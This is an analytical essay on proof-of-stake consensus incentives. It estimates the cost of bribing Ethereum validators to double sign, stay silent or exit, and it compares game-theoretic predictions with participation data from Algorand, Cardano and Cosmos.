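Honest behaviour is not an equilibrium, because the first holder to accept the money gains without doing any damage. The attack fails in one equilibrium, where exactly 33 holders accept, and succeeds in another, where all 100 do. As with the unpaid committee, in which 33 of 100 members could safely stay away, the outcome depends on whether holders can tell that they are pivotal.

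With effective bribes, a lone holder who accepts earns nothing, so honest behaviour is an equilibrium as long as no holder can carry out the attack alone. Everyone accepting is also an equilibrium if no holder is large enough to prevent the attack. Everyone abstaining is an equilibrium too, because nobody can complete a quorum alone. This holds even though running a node is free in this model and the protocol pays for blocks.

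Slashing can make honest behaviour an equilibrium despite guided bribes. If each holder loses a $1 million deposit for double signing, honesty is an equilibrium as long as no bribe exceeds $1 million. But once everyone has accepted a bribe, the coin price falls and the deposits lose value with it, so the more an attack damages the currency, the less the deposits do to stop it. After a 90% fall, a bribe of $100,000 is enough to keep everyone in the attack. For bribes between $100,000 and $1 million, it is stable for everyone to be honest and also for everyone to attack.

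Karakostas and colleagues also show that if total bribes are at most a third of the value of all deposits, there is an equilibrium in which too few parties accept for the attack to succeed. They put that limit at $21.5 billion for Ethereum in January 2024. Even within this limit, there may be another equilibrium in which the attack succeeds.

Validators can be slashed only with proof of an offence, and a missing vote is not proof of one. Someone bribing validators to stay silent therefore only has to cover their lost rewards and absence penalties. The size of the bribe depends largely on the inactivity leak, a penalty that grows the longer blocks fail to become final. Silencing slightly more than a third of Ethereum's roughly 1.12 million validators would stop blocks from becoming final. Each silent validator would lose about 0.05 ether in the first day and 2.3 ether in a week, so compensating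 them all would cost about 19,000 ether for a day but 860,000 for a week.

### Paying validators to leave

A validator that formally exits avoids all these penalties. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* describes a smart contract in which a briber locks money to pay validators for exiting. A validator submits a signed exit message and proof that it was active, and the contract pays automatically, so neither side has to trust the other. Ethereum's rules don't treat any of this as an offence. The departures don't stall the chain, since the quorum shrinks as validators leave, but they raise the share of everyone who stays, including the briber.

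The paper models this as a game in which the briber makes an offer and validators then decide whether to exit. A validator that refuses keeps its future rewards, which rise as others leave. In the paper's example, an operator with 23.9% of the stake wants to hold a third, enough to threaten liveness, so about 317,982 validators would have to exit. (The paper gives the number of active validators as 123,611, but its results match about 1.12 million.) By its formula, which includes income from ordering transactions, a validator's yearly pay would rise from 1.19 to 1.48 ether. The paper discounts future income at 8% a year over nine years, which makes it worth 6.25 years' pay. The bribe is therefore 9.23 ether per validator, about $41,300 at the September 2025 price.

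The paper calls this amount accessible to a motivated attacker, but the total is about 2.9 million ether, or $13 billion. The operator's extra rewards would repay only about 16% of that. The paper estimates that the briber would need at least 250,541 ether a year from outside the protocol. That estimate spreads the cost over nine years without interest, and at the paper's discount rate it would be about 394,000 ether a year.

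The bribe may also be too high, because the model ignores what validators could earn with the 32 ether they get back. If another investment paid 2% a year, a bribe of about 5.2 ether would be enough. But validators could take the money and register again under a new address, which would leave the briber with nothing. The paper suggests paying in instalments for as long as the withdrawn coins are not moved. Exits would also take time, because the Pectra upgrade limited them to 256 ether an epoch. At that rate, this many validators would need about 177 days to leave.

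The paper's contract for buying votes on a rival block is far cheaper, with an estimated total bribe of under 0.09 ether to replace one Ethereum block, because each voter risks only a tiny reward. The attack works only if enough validators will accept bribes and the briber proposes the next two blocks.

The paper proposes higher rewards, which would make it more expensive to bribe validators to leave, but everyone who holds the coin would pay for them through inflation. By the paper's formula, doubling protocol rewards would add about 2.1 million ether to the briber's bill and cost holders about a million ether every year. The paper also proposes paying informers, but this works less well against exits than against double signing, because the protocol allows validators to leave and the contract is public anyway.

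The paper also argues that holding departing validators' deposits for much longer would make the attack impractical, and proposes doing so. At the paper's own discount rate, a six-month delay would add only about 1.2 ether to the 9.23-ether bribe. Doubling the bribe would take a delay of more than four years, and few people would make a deposit on those terms.

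## Comparing predictions with live networks

Much of what participants do on a blockchain is public, so an analyst can check whether they abstain from consensus when doing so is profitable. The analyst needs to compare the model's predictions with measurements from the network and consider what else could explain those measurements. Considering other explanations takes the most care because several things often change at once in a live network.

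### Algorand's reward history

Algorand comes close to an experiment on stake-only rewards because it has changed what it pays for. From its launch, it paid "participation rewards" to everyone who held its coin, the Algo, in proportion to their holdings. Despite the name, an account received the same amount whether or not it had registered to take part in consensus, according to Algorand's documentation. The Algorand Foundation (2021), which supports the network, expected these rewards to exceed 7% for the first half of 2021. By December they had fallen to about 1% a year, according to the Foundation's *Algorand Governance Rewards Period 2* (2021). The Foundation later reported that the last payment was made on 14 May 2022 (Algorand Foundation, 2022).

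A second scheme began in late 2021. It paid holders to commit their coins for a quarter and vote on proposals about the system's future, and the Foundation expected a yield of 9% to 19% a year, depending on how many coins holders committed. Holders earned nothing extra for running a node. These governance rewards ended on 31 March 2025, according to *How do I commit ALGO with Algorand's Community Governance program*, a help page from the wallet provider Exodus.

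Algorand began paying for consensus work in January 2025. According to Algorand Foundation's *Algorand rolls out crypto's most inclusive staking rewards program* (2025), whoever proposes a successful block receives 10 Algos plus half of the block's transaction fees, and the 10-Algo portion falls by 1% every million blocks. An account needs at least 30,000 Algos to qualify for rewards, although anyone with 1 Algo can take part in consensus, according to Algorand Foundation's *How to run a node on Algorand for staking rewards*.

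Under both older schemes, a holder lost no pay by not running a node. Urtho (2023), in *Data mining Algorand for participating accounts*, put the cost of a node below $20 a month. By the abstaining lemma, any holder whose absence wouldn't stop the ledger would have done better by abstaining and saving up to $240 a year. Ending the participation rewards in 2022 should not have changed participation, since holders had received them whether or not they ran a node. Paying for blocks in 2025 should have brought in holders with enough coins to earn back the cost of a node.

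### What holders did

*IRS* gives figures for May 2022, when participation rewards ended. Holders had registered about 1.6 billion of 8.4 billion available Algos for consensus. Of more than 1.7 million active accounts, only 361 had recently taken part. For later dates, the table uses figures from the *December 2025 Algo Insights Report* and the *August 2026 Algo Insights Report* (2026), both by Bonanno, the Foundation's head of analytics. The last column uses the fixed maximum supply of 10 billion Algos because sources count the coins in circulation differently.

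| Date | Pay for consensus work | Algos registered | Registered by holders other than the Foundation | Share of maximum supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | none | 1.6 billion | not reported | 16% |
| Start of 2025 | none | 1.26 billion | 0.46 billion | 12.6% |
| End of 2025 | per block | 1.98 billion | 1.59 billion | 19.8% |
| August 2026 | per block | 2.02 billion | 1.63 billion | 20.2% |

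Most coins were not registered while the work was unpaid. At the start of 2025, the Foundation held 63.5% of the registered coins, and everyone else had registered only about 5% of the coins in circulation. As the lemma implies, ending the participation rewards did not bring holders in, and registered stake had fallen by about a fifth by the start of 2025. In the first year of payment for blocks, the stake registered by others grew about 3.5 times. Total registered stake rose by only 57% because the Foundation halved its own, so the total understates other holders' response.

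The Foundation held 63.5% of the registered stake, and Algorand cannot add blocks when a third of that stake is missing, so the network would have stopped without the Foundation. A profit-seeking holder in that position would stay. But the Foundation exists to support the network and would presumably have stayed anyway, so its behaviour doesn't test the model.

Participation in the governance scheme suggests that low turnout for consensus wasn't due to most holders not paying attention. Holders committed about 2.4 billion Algos to governance per period on average, according to Algorand Foundation's *Governance rewards it's a wrap*, about five times what holders outside the Foundation had registered for consensus at the start of 2025. But governance didn't require running a machine, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rewards from the trouble of running a node.

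The lemma also doesn't explain why 0.46 billion Algos were used in consensus without pay. Algorand's *Staking Rewards*, a page for developers, says holders were expected to run nodes to protect the value of their coins, but fewer did so than the network needed. The 897 accounts then registered averaged about 510,000 Algos each. At an illustrative price of 20 cents, such an account would hold about $100,000 of coins, and its absence would have to lower the price by 0.24% to justify a cost of $240 a year. One account among hundreds is unlikely to have that much effect, so some holders probably ran nodes out of goodwill or on machines that were already running.

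### Other causes of the rise

Joining consensus also became easier in January 2025, when pay changed. Algorand Foundation's *January 2025 Algo Insights Report* (2025) describes new software, NodeKit, that made nodes easier to install, and seven platforms that began offering ways to join. The report attributes the rise to both easy setup and the rewards. Governance pay ended two months later, so holders who wanted an income from their coins had to look elsewhere.

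The node count exaggerates the change in consensus work, because a node can run without voting. The number of nodes rose from 1,398 to 3,894 in that month, while the number of registered accounts rose only from 897 to 1,726 over the whole year.

Registered stake probably understates the change. Under the old rules, an account whose machine had failed stayed registered until its owner removed it or its voting key expired. Since 2025, the protocol can suspend an account that fails to propose a block within 20 times the expected interval. That test is slow for small accounts, and it would probably never catch a node that its owner switched off every night. The protocol also picks one account in 32 at random every 1,000 rounds and requires a signed reply within 200 rounds, or about ten minutes. Each account faces a challenge about once a day, so a node that is off for eight hours a night would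 miss one within about three days on average. The account would then lose its pay until its owner paid a fee to register again.

Growth has since stopped. In August 2026, 78% of the circulating coins were not registered. Validators earned 6.74 million Algos that month, a yield of roughly 4% a year on registered stake. An account with the minimum of 30,000 Algos would earn about 1,200 a year, which covers a $240 node only if an Algo is worth more than 20 cents. Larger accounts easily earn enough to cover a node, so its cost can't explain why so many coins are unregistered. Some may be held at exchanges, in accounts below the minimum or in forgotten wallets, and the profit condition doesn't account for any of these cases.

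### Why the ledger survived

Fooladgar and colleagues predicted in 2019 that Algorand's holders would not cooperate, which was largely right. Their simulations also suggested that defection would severely damage the network. When 5% of nodes defected, about 7% of nodes received no block. When 15% defected, most nodes could not settle on a final block after round 30, and when 30% defected, the network failed within a few rounds. But the real ledger kept running with more than 80% of all coins not taking part in consensus.

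The difference comes from how the holders abstained. In the model, nodes that go offline lose their rewards, so a selfish node stays connected and does nothing, while the protocol still counts its votes towards the total. The actual rule also paid offline accounts, so holders could leave the list of voters without losing rewards, and the number of votes needed for a block fell accordingly. The simulated defectors also stopped passing on messages, whereas on the real network relay nodes supported by the Foundation did this work. The model's simplified payment rule therefore predicted whether holders would participate, but not how their absence would affect the network.

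### Cardano's cloned nodes

On Cardano's incentivised test network, which opened in December 2019, a pool's pay depended on making the blocks expected of it. Karakostas and colleagues report that the network was unstable and forks began to form. Operators responded by running several copies of their node, which improved their connections and let them extend every branch. But the copies didn't coordinate, so they produced different blocks even when extending the same chain, which prolonged existing forks and created new ones.

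The behaviour matches the lossy-network theorem, under which a leader gains from producing a second block when the first might not arrive. But the same 2022 paper contains both the theorem and this account of the test network, so the theorem explained the event after it happened. The paper cites a Reddit thread for the operators' motives and gives no figures for the number of copies or the share of blocks lost.

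Some operators may have wanted a backup, or set one up badly. Others may have cared less about the rules because the network was a test. A reply in laplasz's Cardano forum thread, *How should Cardano pool operators deal with adversarial nodes causing forks?*, said people had discussed the problem for a very long time and called running several nodes with one secret key among the worst things an operator can do. *Community and stake pool reactions to the Shelley Incentivized Testnet*, by IOG, the company developing Cardano, left open how far the protocol, rather than the community, should prevent such behaviour.

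The theorem suggests a way to tell these motives apart. In the earlier example, a second block was worth signing when the network lost 10% of blocks. If the network lost only 1%, the second block would bring in 0.99 coins on average and cost 1. Operators who cloned for money should therefore have stopped as the network improved. Large pools should also have cloned more than small ones, because they lead more slots. Backup machines would cause conflicts mainly when a machine failed or restarted, however reliable the network was.

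An analyst looking for double signing has to count conflicting blocks signed with the same key for the same slot, rather than forks, because forks can have other causes. Cardano's main network split in two on 21 November 2025 (Zinetti, 2025, *November 2025 Incident*). Intersect's *Incident report* traced the split to a malformed transaction that exploited a software bug.

### Turnout on Ethereum and Cosmos

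Ethereum and Cosmos both discourage absence, so most of their validators should participate. In *CoBRA*, Avarikioti, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues (2025) examined one million consecutive Cosmos blocks, about ten weeks' worth. Participation exceeded five-sixths in more than 99% of them. The rest came in spells of low participation lasting up to 147 blocks, or about 15 minutes. For Ethereum, they cite average daily participation consistently above 99%, from a source they consulted in September 2024.

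They collected these figures to see whether a new rule for confirming transactions would work in practice. Their model assumes that rewards exceed the cost of running a validator, so the figures can't confirm that assumption. The Cosmos threshold is also a coarse measure. If 100 validators with equal power each skipped one vote in twenty at random, practically every block would still pass it.

Ethereum's high turnout fits its reward rules. By the earlier figures, an hour offline costs a home validator about 37 cents and saves about 2 cents. But small operators have little financial reason to aim for perfect uptime. A home validator that is offline 1% of the time loses $33 a year, which hardly justifies a weekend spent improving the setup. An operator with 1,000 validators loses $33,000 through the same downtime. If rewards explain the last percentage point of turnout, they probably do so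 through operators of that size.

Habit could also produce high turnout, since standard software votes automatically once installed. Operators who run validators for customers might also vote to protect their reputation. Nodely's *Algorand Incentives pre-Guide* predicted that monitoring tools would show which staking pools performed poorly and that those pools' users would move elsewhere.

Ethereum's 99% turnout counts only validators that have made a deposit, while Algorand's 22% is a share of all coins in circulation, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Among registered accounts, Algorand's turnout must have been well above two-thirds, or the ledger would have stopped. Neither figure shows whether voters checked the blocks they voted for.

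### Why a quiet record proves little

A ledger with a 25% chance of being attacked each year would still go four years without an attack about a third of the time. At 50% a year, it would do so about 6% of the time. This calculation treats the years as independent, but attacks can cluster, as the three on Ethereum Classic in August 2020 did.

The ledger shows what honest operators earn, but analysts have to estimate the earnings from an attack nobody has tried. People may not try a profitable deviation because they haven't noticed it, lack the software or partners, fear prosecution, or think it wrong. Honest behaviour may then pass the stability tests only with a large ε, and it could end if the possible gain rises.

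Most Algorand holders abstained, which required no action. An attack that needs custom software and many accomplices, however, may never happen even if it would be profitable. When deviations do occur, they are not necessarily responses to incentives, since a missed vote or a double signature can be an accident.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation for high turnout leads to a different expectation about who stays online and when they stop.

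| Why operators stay online | What the data should then show |
|---|---|
| Pay and penalties | Turnout changes soon after pay or costs change, mostly among operators close to breaking even |
| Habit and default settings | Turnout hardly reacts to pay but changes when the standard software does |
| Professional operators | Turnout rises with the number of validators an operator runs, and one failure takes many offline at once |
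| Reputation | Operators with public names do better than anonymous ones of the same size and pay |

Rule changes that affect only some participants are especially useful. Algorand, for example, lets only accounts with at least 30,000 Algos earn block rewards directly, though holders with 29,000 and 31,000 Algos are probably much alike. The ledger records both balances and registrations, so an analyst could compare how many accounts of each size registered before and after January 2025. If easier software caused the rise, registrations should have grown in both groups. If pay caused it, they should have grown much more among the larger accounts. Some holders will have bought coins to reach the minimum, so the analyst should sort accounts by their balances before the community vote that set it. Accounts also have to opt in to receive block rewards, so the number that qualify and vote without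 opting in is a rough count of people who take part for other reasons.

Ethereum's 2025 cut in the immediate slashing fine provides another test. Backup machines can cause accidental double signatures, and the cut made these much cheaper. If home validators respond to money, more of them should now run backups, and there should be fewer outages and more accidental double signatures. If they run whatever their software sets up by default, the rates of outages and double signatures should not change much.
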